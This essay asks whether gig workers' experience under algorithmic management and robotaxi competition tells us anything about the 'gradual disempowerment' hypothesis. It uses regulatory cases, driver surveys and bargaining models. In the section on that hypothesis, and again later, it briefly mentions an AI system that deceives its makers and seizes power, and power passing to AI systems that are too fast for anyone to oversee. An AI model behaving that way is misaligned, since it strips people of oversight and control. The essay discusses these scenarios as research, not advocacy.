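# Does gig work tell us what happens when human labor is no longer needed?

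## Gig platforms, gradual disempowerment and the question that joins them

Gig work is work that people take on one task at a time, without a standing job, and usually find through a phone app. Labor platforms, such as Uber, DoorDash and Deliveroo, are companies whose apps match customers with workers paid by the task. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) cites an estimate that platform work of all kinds made up as much as 12 percent of the world's labor force in 2022. Drivers and couriers for these companies deal mainly with software, which offers them jobs, sets their pay, collects their ratings and can close their accounts. That makes gig work a natural place to look for clues about what would happen to people's influence if AI systems could do most of the work that companies and governments now need people for. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose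 influence over economies, states and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. But platforms still need their drivers and couriers, so it is not obvious what these workers' experience can teach us about a world that no longer needed them.

On June 25, 2024, rideshare driver Bernard Moses and about a dozen others handed out flyers at Chicago's O'Hare airport, wearing red boards with two slogans, "Fired By An App" and "No Uber Without Drivers", as Capital & Main reported in *Rideshare Drivers Demand End to 'Firing by App'* (2024). Uber had closed Moses's account the month before. When he went to the company's office to ask why, a representative told him that a customer had felt uncomfortable with him. Uber confirmed that it had reviewed the case and said it had contacted him, but gave the press no reasons. He still drove for Lyft, a rival, but his income had fallen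 by almost half. Both slogans are roughly accurate. Uber can shut out a driver before anyone has spoken to him, but if every driver in Chicago logged off at once, it would have no rides to sell there except any it could supply with driverless cars.

### How a platform directs its workers

An Uber customer sees a fare and, if it seems acceptable, requests a ride. Software then picks the driver who gets the offer. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) states that the software evaluates all the open requests and available drivers in an area together, so the closest driver does not always get the trip. The driver sees the pay and, in most markets, the pickup point, destination and expected travel time, and may accept the offer, decline it or let it lapse. Many drivers also keep a rival's app open and take the better offer. The platform keeps a share of the customer's payment, called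 the platform fee rate.

When requests outnumber free drivers in a neighborhood, surge pricing raises the fare there. Some customers then wait, and drivers come to the area or stay online. Uber says that without surge pricing, when drivers are scarce and the software sends the nearest one, some customers can be matched with a driver who is far away. Those drivers earn less because they spend their time driving unpaid to distant pickups, so some log off and the shortage gets worse. The economists Juan Camilo Castillo and Glen Weyl and the Uber scientist Dan Knoepfle analyzed this spiral under the name "wild goose chase". Uber has an interest in defending surge pricing, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means a ride service can start to fail well before the last driver leaves.

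Algorithmic management is researchers' term for using software to assign work, set pay, rate workers and remove them. Lindsey Cameron, who studies it at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but will interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Some drivers follow every suggestion, while others switch the app off and on, move to busier areas or turn down several rides in a row in the hope of raising the fare. Cameron thinks these small choices are real but also serve the company, because they keep people online. She finds the same methods in warehouses, at supermarket checkouts and in offices. In all of these places, software has taken over much of the manager's job, but people still do the work being managed.

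Individual workers are weakest when platforms remove them from the app, which platforms call deactivation, and this is also where the two sides disagree most about the facts. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over its treatment of European drivers between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from about 170 drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board noted in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) that Uber has since stopped the practice and has appealed the fine. Uber disputes part of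 the finding, maintaining that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Uber says that in the United States humans are involved at every stage of deactivation, including a manual check of each request for review. But that check happens only after the driver has lost access, and only if the driver asks for it. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund surveyed 341 drivers whom Uber or Lyft had removed, and more than two-thirds said they had received no notice, according to Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers*. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* reports that of 154 Uber drivers in the fund's study who had tried to appeal, 95 percent were still locked out.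 Both groups campaign on the drivers' behalf, and a survey of removed drivers will tend to miss those who got their accounts back, so the 95 percent is a poor guide to how often appeals succeed. That gap in the survey is less likely to explain the reports of missing notice, because whether a driver received a warning does not depend on how the appeal came out.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

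Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They wrote it as an alternative to the more usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a system deceives its makers and then seizes power quickly. Their scenario needs no plot and no jump in capability. It rests on six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing about these systems guarantees it.
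2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these influences weaken, and outcomes can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
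5. The systems depend on one another, so that a failure in one can aggravate failures in the others.
6. If enough of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

In this argument, "alignment" means how well a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies as well as to software, and they do not claim that present societies are just. Alignment is explicit when people steer a system on purpose. Implicit alignment is easier to overlook, and it comes from the system's reliance on people. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money to buy it, mainly from paid work, and nobody has to vote for it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of national output, and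 the labor share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, is about 60 percent. People make most of what the economy produces and buy most of it too, so it mostly produces things that people want.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would reduce this reliance on people, even if nobody wanted the final result. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and social contributions on human workers and must follow minimum wage and safety rules, while AI has few equivalent costs. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions will fall behind one that does not. And once people expect machines to take over some kind of work, fewer of them will train for it, which speeds up the replacement.

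Kulveit and colleagues list strikes with boycotts and donations among the ways people deliberately steer the economy, so a strike counts as explicit in their scheme. But most of its force is implicit, because it comes from the work not getting done. They conclude that where employers have AI alternatives, human workers and their unions lose leverage, which is the ability to win concessions by imposing losses on the other side or threatening to. This part of the hypothesis applies most directly to gig work, because platform workers do strike and we can look at what they got.

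A vote does not depend on the voter's usefulness in the same way, but states have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need did much to make governments responsive. A state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse to obey. The need is weaker in rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can be less attentive to the people they rule. A state that drew its income from taxes on AI companies and relied on automated policing might keep holding elections that mattered less and less.

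How convincing this argument is depends on what one thinks made states responsive to their people. To the extent that it was the government's need for workers and soldiers, the protection ends with that need, but some of it could last if organized movements, law and conviction also played a part. Kulveit and colleagues are cautious on this point. They write that the implicit pressures may be even more significant than elections, and they do not try to measure either.

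They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas and customs have so far needed people to adopt and spread them, which limited how harmful they could become, because a community ruined by a bad idea could not pass it on. That limit weakens if AI systems produce, select and repeat much of the culture in circulation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on the three systems to correct each other. If a government taxed the AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, the problem would shift to the government. Citizens who live on state payments and pay little tax have less influence over the government, and it has more over them. Companies, meanwhile, can spend their new wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and win rules that make them even richer.

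Disempowerment can be relative or, more severely, absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, through investments or state payments, but their influence over economic and political decisions shrinks toward zero. Economic growth might be excellent throughout. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that human life depends on. A group can lose influence while its income holds up, so we can't tell from present-day workers' wages alone whether the process has begun.

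All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they all share. If progress stopped while economies still needed people for much of the work, the third claim would hold only in part, and people would keep some of the influence that comes from being useful.

### Economic necessity and individual replaceability

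The hypothesis is about workers losing their economic necessity. Workers are economically necessary when production would fall seriously if they stopped working as a group. Individual replaceability is how easily an employer or platform can replace one worker with another, even when it needs workers as a group. "They don't need you" can refer to either the loss of economic necessity or individual replaceability, and people who write about gig work and automation easily confuse the two.

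Uber needs enough drivers but can do without nearly any particular one. The Chicago Gig Alliance, a drivers' organization, counted 10,000 permanent deactivations by ride-hailing companies in the city between 2020 and its report in 2023, including 4,000 in 2022 alone, according to Capital & Main. Rides continued anyway, and the travelers who received flyers from the protesters at O'Hare were waiting for pickup. Yet Uber warned investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that it has too few drivers in most of the places where it operates and expects the shortage to continue. It has at times paid bonuses so large that a driver's total earnings from a trip matched or exceeded what the customer paid. In the same report, Uber says it ends access for users with low ratings.

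The typical driver stays with the platform for less than six months, according to the studies from 2018 to 2021 that Cameron and colleagues cite. If that still holds, a platform replaces much of its workforce each year but still needs drivers to operate.

Drivers' leverage depends on how many of them log off at once. One driver who logs off in protest costs Uber almost nothing, because the software offers the trip to somebody else. If a few hundred log off, fares surge, and the higher fares attract drivers who had stayed at home or had not joined the protest. In effect, the higher fares pay for strikebreakers. The platform begins to lose trips in earnest only when more drivers leave than higher fares can bring in. In a log-off strike, platform workers turn off the app together for a set time, and its success depends on getting past that point. Uber tells investors that driver protests in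 India, the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere have interrupted its business.

Being needed gives workers potential bargaining power, but they can use it only by acting together, which is hard when each of them is easy to replace. A driver who fears deactivation, has never met the other drivers and may be gone in six months has little reason to join in. Platforms still need drivers just as much, but the drivers can get less in return.

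Whether labor is needed also depends on who needs it. Uber needs its drivers more than a city with buses, taxis and a rival app does. The hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues is about how much entire economies and states need human work of any kind. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver in the car, could replace drivers while hospitals, building sites and schools still could not open without people. Uber warns that its investment in autonomous vehicles may "reduce the need for Drivers". A driver who lost her income that way could still look for work in another trade that needed people.

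### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old, for example, looks up the accidents of other nineteen-year-olds. But every case belongs to many classes. The same applicant may live in a village, drive an old van and use it only on Sundays, and each of those groups has its own accident record. The insurer can't choose among these records without some view of what causes accidents.

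Forecasts about AI and work also depend on what we compare AI with. If it is like weaving machines, washing machines and calculators, the record is fairly reassuring, because those machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues reject that comparison. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, they argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left the more complex ones to people, whereas AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work. Someone using a calculator still has to decide which sums are worth doing, but AI systems can increasingly decide that too. A critic could accept every fact about earlier machines and still disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether AI is comparable to them.

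A reference class misleads when its members resemble the new case in some conspicuous way but differ from it in whatever produces the outcome. Admitting only close matches reduces that risk but leaves few cases. Gradual disempowerment has no exact match, because no society has stopped needing human labor. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that implicit alignment is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen its absence. The evidence therefore has to come from partial matches, such as the oil states they discuss. Gig work is another candidate. It involves software, workers with little individual power and, in some cities now, competition from driverless cars, but its companies cannot yet operate at scale without people.

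### Two readings of gig work

On one reading, gig work is a misleading guide to a world that no longer needs human labor. Platforms can easily replace any one driver or courier, but they need them as a group, and that need gives the workers' strikes, resignations and lobbying leverage. What has happened to them would then be evidence about workers with little bargaining power in a labor market that still functions, but little evidence about people whose work nobody needs.

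On the other reading, gig work is an early stage of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Software first takes over directing the work and makes each worker easier to replace. Machines later take over the work itself, so workers lose their leverage gradually. If so, platform workers would be among the first people in whom this process could be observed.

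## The arguments for and against using gig work as a guide

No published author seems to have framed the choice between these two readings in exactly this way. Some of the premises come from writing about AI and political power, and others come from research on gig work. Together they support three arguments against the comparison and four for it.

### False reassurance

Platform workers have won some concessions from companies that manage them by software, and it is tempting to conclude that people in general could do the same as AI spreads. The objection runs as follows:

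1. Platform workers won their concessions because platforms would lose business if drivers and couriers as a group stopped working.
2. In the condition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies and states would lose little if people stopped working.
3. So these concessions are no evidence that people could win anything similar in that condition.

This argument works only if economic necessity explains what the workers won, which is doubtful for some gains. A Dutch regulator, for example, fined Uber after drivers complained, not because a log-off strike forced it to. People whose work nobody needs might still win things through courts, regulators and elections. But regulators and legislatures may protect drivers only because states depend on working citizens. If so, legal gains also rest on economic necessity, just less directly.

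The objection also discounts only successes. If workers whom platforms still need have won very little, it gives us no reason to ignore that.

### Whether rights outlast the power to withhold labor

In *AI & Jobs*, an essay about what would happen if AI did nearly all human work, Anton Leicht describes a "thin veneer" view of society. On this view, democratic institutions, welfare and charity depend on bargaining power. They exist because people could otherwise strike, stop buying or revolt, and groups gained rights when they had the power to take them. Once AI does the work, those who control it would have no reason to pay for anyone else's good life. *The Intelligence Curse* calls this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse".

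Giving people money to spend would not restore their leverage. A government could stop paying everyone an income and cut taxes, and total spending would stay about the same because the owners of AI would spend the money they no longer paid in tax. Giving everyone a share of computing power would also fail, because people with no other leverage could not stop someone from taking it away.

Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that a group has a say in its country's political order if it can coordinate and also has either the means of violence or work that others depend on. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor, scattered and illiterate to coordinate. Soviet citizens were literate and had fairly modern communications, but the state watched and censored them. Drivers and couriers also do work that their companies depend on and find it hard to coordinate, so by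 this formula they would be weak even before machines replace any of them.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* gives a historical version of the argument. Industrialization brought large numbers of workers together in cities and in firms that mattered to the economy, which made organizing easier and strikes more effective. Twentieth-century workers in North America and Europe used strikes as economic leverage, but Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, lists strikes together with the rights to form unions and bargain collectively. It is hard to say how much the workers owed to strikes and how much to those rights.

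In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that capital and labor have depended on each other throughout history, and that capable AI and robots would end that dependence. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI, cites oil states as a precedent, as Kulveit and colleagues do, but overstates the case by saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those two governments have paid for extensive public services while giving citizens little say over policy, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

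Others think that property and institutions could do what labor does now. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to live. They still expect most people to be much better off, because people also earn money from investments. According to Leicht, they also think that societies have redistributed more as they grew richer and would probably continue to. Leicht doubts there is a convincing structural reason for this to continue, and he thinks leverage better explains the trend so far. But he grants that the trend continued through an earlier shift in leverage, when smaller, more technical armies replaced mass ones.

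Leicht is less convinced that abundance would make a decent life cheap for everyone. A 1900 coal miner's standard of living might cost little today, but nobody sells it. Governments also cut programs that cost them little. Leicht points to the United States, which cut its foreign aid despite its small cost and large reported benefits.

Retired people may be the best evidence that influence can survive without work. Borretti mentions them as one way his own prediction could fail, because older people in Western countries mostly have no jobs, yet he considers them the most powerful group there. They have votes and property. They also have the sympathy of working people who expect to retire one day, which might not extend to people who had never worked.

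Leicht's "thick veneer" view depends on this kind of fellow feeling. He thinks institutions would keep working for some time after full automation, out of habit and shared values. But people support redistribution partly because most of them work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help themselves. If only a few people still held power over the economy, they might come to see everyone else as freeloaders, and everyone else would have no leverage to win back what they lost. His view seems more plausible than either extreme, but it is hard to test, because even a welfare system that still worked ten years after automation would be consistent with it.

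Voting might also continue but matter less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions treat human deliberation as slow and expensive and hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to challenge those decisions, although they keep their voting rights and formal authority. This could happen, but it is a prediction about institutions after human-level AI, and nobody has observed the whole loop.

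A law that drivers won through politics is therefore better evidence about a world without work than a pay rise they won by logging off. But it doesn't show whether such a law would last in that world.

### Special weaknesses and other jobs

Gig work could also mislead us in the opposite direction, by making people look weaker than they would be. Platform workers are weak for at least three reasons that have little to do with machines replacing them: platforms treat them as contractors, almost anyone can join, and they work apart from one another. Most citizens are not in that position. If these features explain the workers' losses, we can learn little from them about what would happen to everyone else.

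Contractor status is the best support for this argument. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) point out in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* that platforms exploit gaps in labor law to deny contractors a minimum wage, sick pay and protection against unfair dismissal. Many platform workers are also migrants or members of other groups with less access to secure jobs. A legislature could change the contractor rules without making anyone's labor more or less necessary.

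Automation could spread gig work's easy entry to other kinds of work. About one in five workers who had lost a job, hours or pay over two years turned to gig work, according to Federal Reserve data cited by Quartz. In China, where some 200 million people do gig work, the number of ride-hailing drivers tripled between 2020 and 2024. Delivery drivers there earn about a dollar an order and routinely work 14-hour days. If AI pushed many people out of office jobs, they would look for whatever paid work remained, and those jobs could become as crowded as delivery is now.

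The same may be true of isolation. *OpenCourier* (2025), a proposal for community-owned delivery platforms, cites research showing that automation at work can itself isolate people and weaken their collective bargaining. Replacing supervisors and team meetings with software might have similar effects in an office. But Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the workers earlier machines displaced. So drivers' legal status is a good reason to discount what has happened to them, but crowding and isolation may be early signs of what other workers will face.

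Another objection is that a driver who loses the work can look for a different job, whereas under the full hypothesis there are hardly any jobs left in which people can compete with machines. We would then learn little about that world from her experience, which would probably make it look too comfortable.

This is right about income but less clearly so about bargaining power. Borretti imagines a future in which AI produces most goods and people move into what the economist Alex Imas calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly because a person does the work. It includes therapists, personal chefs, craft brewers and live performers. Borretti thinks that even if everyone had a job, they would be powerless, because nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike. He overstates the point, since Imas's list also includes nurses and childcare workers, whose strikes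 quickly cause harm. But a driver who becomes a fitness instructor may earn as much as before and lose the power to disrupt anything by striking. We will miss that loss if we only count how many displaced drivers found work.

### Watching the need decline

The argument for using gig work as a guide starts with the fact that the need for human labor can fall gradually. A city needs its drivers a little less when robotaxis provide a tenth of the rides, and much less when they provide half. If workers lose leverage as they become less needed, the early part of that loss should be visible among drivers well before it reaches most other workers.

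But workers' leverage may not follow the need for their labor so closely. Borretti raises this problem with his own theory. As countries moved from factories and farms to services, fewer people could stop the economy by striking, yet politics did not become more authoritarian. He answers that a small group with that power is enough. About 80 percent of the French economy is services, but workers in the rest can still paralyze the country with strikes, and everyone else benefits from their power. If so, leverage could last until AI replaced the last truck drivers and dockworkers, and disappear soon after. Borretti does not much like this answer because it is hard to falsify.

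Wages could be misleading too. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. An observer who saw only the early stages would conclude that automation was good for workers.

Jedlička doubts that the decline would be smooth. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedbacks that make disempowerment worse but none that slow it down. In their account, people are mostly onlookers, and an AI-assisted security apparatus prevents any revolution. He thinks this overlooks how people have repeatedly formed opinions about disruptive technologies and organized against them, while those who profit from the technologies have organized in response. Institutions also differ, so the United States, the European Union and China may follow separate paths. He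 uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the AI arrives.

Jedlička's historical examples are less persuasive than his criticism. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, but Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that successful resistance requires leverage, which they expect people to lose. Still, if resistance can change the outcome, drivers' campaigns against robotaxis are part of the process we are trying to predict. And if countries follow separate paths, one city's experience is a poor guide to what will happen in a city with different laws.

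A reader commenting on *Automation and political power* expects a "hybrid" period in which AI still has to work with people. People would then keep some bargaining power through the assets they own, and AI might make it easier for them to coordinate. A mixed fleet, in which human drivers and driverless cars supply the same ride service, is a small version of such a period. Studying one can show us how workers fare while automation is partial, but not how they fare once it is complete.

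### Losing control while still needed

Muldoon and Raekstad describe in detail what platform workers have lost, drawing on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that understands freedom as the absence of domination. By their definition, one person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices in ways she cannot control. Attaching a penalty to one of her options counts as interference, even if she chooses that option anyway. Good pay does not remove the domination, because he still has the power to interfere.

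They call domination algorithmic when an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how the power operates, so that instructions can reach a worker without any human interpreting them. Platform software enlarges three powers that managers already had:

- Managers control information. In one early study, an Uber driver saw a passenger's rating but not the destination before accepting a trip. (Uber now shows the destination in most markets.)
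- Managers decide who does which task and on what terms. Software can change the pay for a task in real time, and workers have no say in when or how.
- Managers assess workers and reward or punish them. Platforms do this partly through customer ratings, which drivers have little chance to contest.

Muldoon and Raekstad hold the owners and managers responsible for this domination. They think the owners and managers would still be responsible even if the software needed almost no human intervention, because people chose to install it and keep it running.

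From this we might reason as follows:

1. Platforms need their workers as a group.
2. Those workers have nevertheless lost much control over their work.
3. So people would lose even more control if nobody needed their work.

The conclusion follows only if the platforms' need for workers limited the loss. If it did not, workers would not lose more when that need ended.

The evidence for that further premise is mixed. Uber has paid large bonuses where drivers were scarce, so its need for them seems to support their pay. That need is less likely to protect any one driver from deactivation, since each is easy to replace. Muldoon and Raekstad's account also gives the premise little support, since they trace the domination to who owns and runs the platform. They think worker-owned cooperatives such as CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives with its own dispatch software, could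 use algorithms without dominating anyone. If they are right, ownership might matter more to drivers' freedom than whether the company needs them.

Nineteenth-century labor republicans held that workers are unfree partly because they must work for some employer to live. In a world without work, people with a guaranteed income would escape that form of domination. But whoever paid the income could hold a similar power over the recipients, unless the recipients could control how the payer used that power.

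Kulveit and colleagues reason about history in a similar way. Societies that still relied on people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They argue that this reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to support basic needs, so without it even those limits might disappear. They state explicitly that the need for people set the limit, which supplies the missing step in the reasoning. Whether they are right is a question about history, and gig work provides only a little evidence on it.

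### Shared mechanisms and a shared industry

Gig workers could fare differently from people in general even if some of the same causes were at work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies toward AI, and they expect AI-run systems to become too complex for people to follow. If both pressures already operate on platforms, studying platforms should teach us something about how these pressures operate elsewhere.

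There is good evidence that they do. Muldoon and Raekstad note that a handful of human managers oversee thousands of drivers. A rival that paid people to dispatch every trip would find it hard to match those costs. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) describes how companies have extended price discrimination, long familiar to consumers, to pay, using software that varies what workers earn by methods they cannot see.

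Donoghue, in *Freedom under algorithms*, argues that such opacity stops people from foreseeing the results of their choices. He imagines a diner who orders the healthiest dish on the menu and gets something apparently random every time. She can still choose, but choosing no longer helps her eat well. He gives two reasons why this happens under algorithmic management. Making an algorithm more resilient in a changing world also makes its output less predictable. And workers can often guess what a human boss will do from ordinary social contact, which they don't have with software.

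Legal scholars and sociologists have also treated platforms as an early case. *Data Laws at Work*, in the Yale Law Journal, calls platform work a "canary in the coal mine" for automated control of workers. Platforms could experiment with this control first because they often treated workers as self-employed, which left those workers outside employment law. In *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*, Casilli describes platforms as testing grounds for methods that industrialists plan to use on workers everywhere, and sees task-based pay and algorithmic oversight spreading into previously stable professions.

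These writers are mostly concerned with how employers treat workers. On a platform, the opacity serves owners and managers who know broadly what they want from the software. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment also includes the possibility that power passes to the AI systems themselves, because they work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. We can learn a good deal from gig work about how some people use software to gain power over others, which is the danger that worries Carvalho most, but much less about whether the owners would keep control.

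The remaining argument is that gig work is an actual case of machines replacing workers, as well as an analogy for it. Ride-hailing companies use software to manage drivers, and the same industry is now introducing driverless cars. We can therefore compare drivers' bargaining power before and after those cars arrive, in the same cities and often on the same apps. No other candidate for the reference class has quite this combination of algorithmic management and direct replacement.

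But the order of events does not show that one led to the other. Robotaxis could also replace taxi drivers who had never used an app, and engineers might have built them even if Uber had never existed. Before calling gig work an early stage of replacement, we would want some evidence that it made the later stage easier. It plausibly does, because a robotaxi company that joins a platform can use its existing customers, payment system and dispatch software instead of having to find or build its own. Until someone shows that these advantages sped up replacement, the argument supports watching the industry closely, but gives weaker support to the claim that algorithmic management leads to a world without drivers.

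### Four tests for the evidence

Much of this disagreement depends on facts we can look for, such as whether workers' leverage falls steadily or suddenly as substitutes spread. If drivers' pay and bargaining success decline roughly in step with the growth of robotaxis, early observations are useful warnings. If leverage holds up until some threshold and then collapses, as Borretti's reasoning about truckers and dockworkers suggests it might, we would learn very little from a calm first few years.

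It also matters whether workers won their gains by withholding labor or through politics. The two are hard to separate when a strike leads to a law, so we have to look at who conceded, what they stood to lose, and whether drivers could have won the same thing without logging off. Gains that depended on companies losing rides are a poor guide to a world that does not need drivers, but gains won through voters, courts or regulators might still be possible there if they would still respond to people without economic leverage.

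A third test is whether gains such as minimum pay rules and appeal rights last once companies no longer need the drivers who won them. If the gains disappear soon afterward, that would support the thin veneer view. If they last a few years, that would count against the thin veneer view and mean that institutions have some strength of their own. It would be little evidence either way about Leicht's thick veneer view, which allows for a long delay before institutions decay.

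A final question is whether workers can slow their own replacement while they still have leverage. *Strike while AI is hot*, by the British think tank IPPR, calls for early action to shape the outcome. It proposes that employers should have to disclose their use of AI and consult workers about it, or even negotiate, and that workers should have new bargaining rights and seats on company boards. Leicht also wants institutions to prepare before people lose their leverage, but he worries that public anger will produce clumsier measures, such as requiring a human driver in every robotaxi. For a driver who wants to keep working, that rule might be the most valuable concession of all, but it would last only as long as drivers or their allies could defend it.

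## Economic models of leverage when machines can do the work

As robotaxis spread, drivers might lose leverage gradually, or keep most of it for years and then lose it quickly. We cannot tell from economic models which will happen, but we can use them to see what each outcome would depend on. In some models, workers can lose leverage before a machine has replaced anyone.

### The threat of replacement

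In *Losing Leverage*, the legal scholar Estlund (2023) argues that workers' power in the labor market depends on what each side would lose if the employment ended. An employee is in a strong position if she could easily find a comparable job and her employer would struggle to replace her. Anything that makes her cheaper to replace weakens her position, even if her prospects elsewhere stay the same.

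Since the 1970s, American companies have found many cheaper ways to replace their employees. They contract work out to suppliers, move it abroad or give it to people they class as independent contractors, as Uber does. When employees strike over pay, US law lets the employer hire permanent replacements, a right that employers lack in nearly all other advanced industrial democracies. Automation gives companies another way to replace employees.

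Estlund's main claim is that these options weaken workers even when employers don't use them. She calls this the "replacement-threat effect" and compares it to the way some nonunion firms raise pay because they fear their workers will organize. The threat matters more when an employer could carry it out more easily. She offers the idea as a hypothesis and says she lacks the tools to test it.

Drivers acting as a group face different threats from other drivers and from robotaxis. A substitute driver can join a strike, and once enough drivers have joined, the platform runs out of human substitutes, but it can still use robotaxis. Estlund lists both kinds of replacement together, which makes sense for a single employee who wants a raise. But when drivers log off together, only the robotaxis reduce how much the platform needs them as a group.

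*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) models a similar idea mathematically. In each period, every firm with a vacancy draws a random cost of automating the job. If the cost is low enough, the firm buys a machine; otherwise, it looks for a worker. Most vacancies still go to workers. But a firm that might be able to automate has less to lose if wage negotiations fail, so it can hold out for a lower wage.

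Suppose an hour of a worker's time brings a firm $40, and she could earn $15 elsewhere. If the firm has no alternative and the two split the $25 gain equally, she earns $27.50. Now suppose the firm could rent a machine to do the same work for $30 an hour, which would leave it $10. The gain from hiring her instead is only $15, so an equal split gives her $22.50. Her pay falls by $5 even though the firm never rents the machine, which costs more than her original wage.

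She might answer that the firm wouldn't carry out its threat, because it made $12.50 an hour from her work at the old wage and would make only $10 with the machine. In some theories of bargaining she would be right, and the machine would have no effect until it cost less than $27.50. So how far the machine's cost must fall before the threat matters depends on how firms and workers actually bargain.

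Leduc and Liu fitted their model to American data from 1985 onward to explain why unemployment and vacancies swing so much while wages move so little. They argue that automating is most attractive to firms in a boom, and that the threat of it holds down the large raises workers would otherwise win. Without that threat, they estimate, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers would swing 36 percent less relative to wages. They also found, across 15 industries between 2001 and 2019, that when computer equipment became cheaper, vacancies rose and unemployment fell more in the industries whose work was easier to automate.

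This supports the mechanism but does not measure how much pay any group of workers lost because of it. The net effect on jobs is also ambiguous, because firms may create more vacancies when the option of filling them with either a worker or a machine makes each one worth more. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), an Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, goes further, concluding that automation contributed substantially to the fall in the labor share over the previous two decades.

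Drivers do not negotiate their pay individually, so the threat of robotaxis would affect them mainly when they bargain as a group or press for a law. If it does affect them, comparing their leverage before and after robotaxis arrive will understate the loss, because drivers may already be weaker in cities where people expect the cars to come.

### A strike against a mixed fleet

Once robotaxis can carry passengers during a strike, they weaken the strike directly as well as posing a threat to drivers. In a hypothetical city, customers want 10,000 rides an hour and 40 percent of drivers log off. If drivers can normally provide 11,000 rides and there are no robotaxis, the strike cuts capacity to 6,600, and 34 percent of the rides go unserved. If drivers can normally provide 6,000 rides and robotaxis 5,000, the same strike cuts capacity to 8,600, and 14 percent go unserved. If robotaxis can provide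 all 10,000 rides, the strike has no effect on service.

Here the drivers' leverage declines steadily. With total capacity fixed at 11,000 rides an hour, each additional 1,000 rides that robotaxis can provide reduces the number lost to the strike by 400. Once robotaxis can provide 8,500, the strike no longer causes any lost rides. Drivers could still provide 2,500 rides an hour at that point, so a strike of this size would become useless while many of them still had work.

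They could make up for this by getting more drivers to join. In the city with 5,000 robotaxi rides, about 73 percent of drivers would have to log off to do as much damage as 40 percent did before. But organizing 73 percent of a workforce that rarely meets is much harder, and even if every driver went on strike, half the customers would still get a ride.

The arithmetic assumes fixed fares. If fares rose during the strike and drew in other drivers, fewer rides would go unserved in both the city with no robotaxis and the one with 5,000 robotaxi rides. The arithmetic also assumes that robotaxis can go anywhere in the city. If they operated only in the center, drivers would keep most of their leverage at the airport and in the suburbs.

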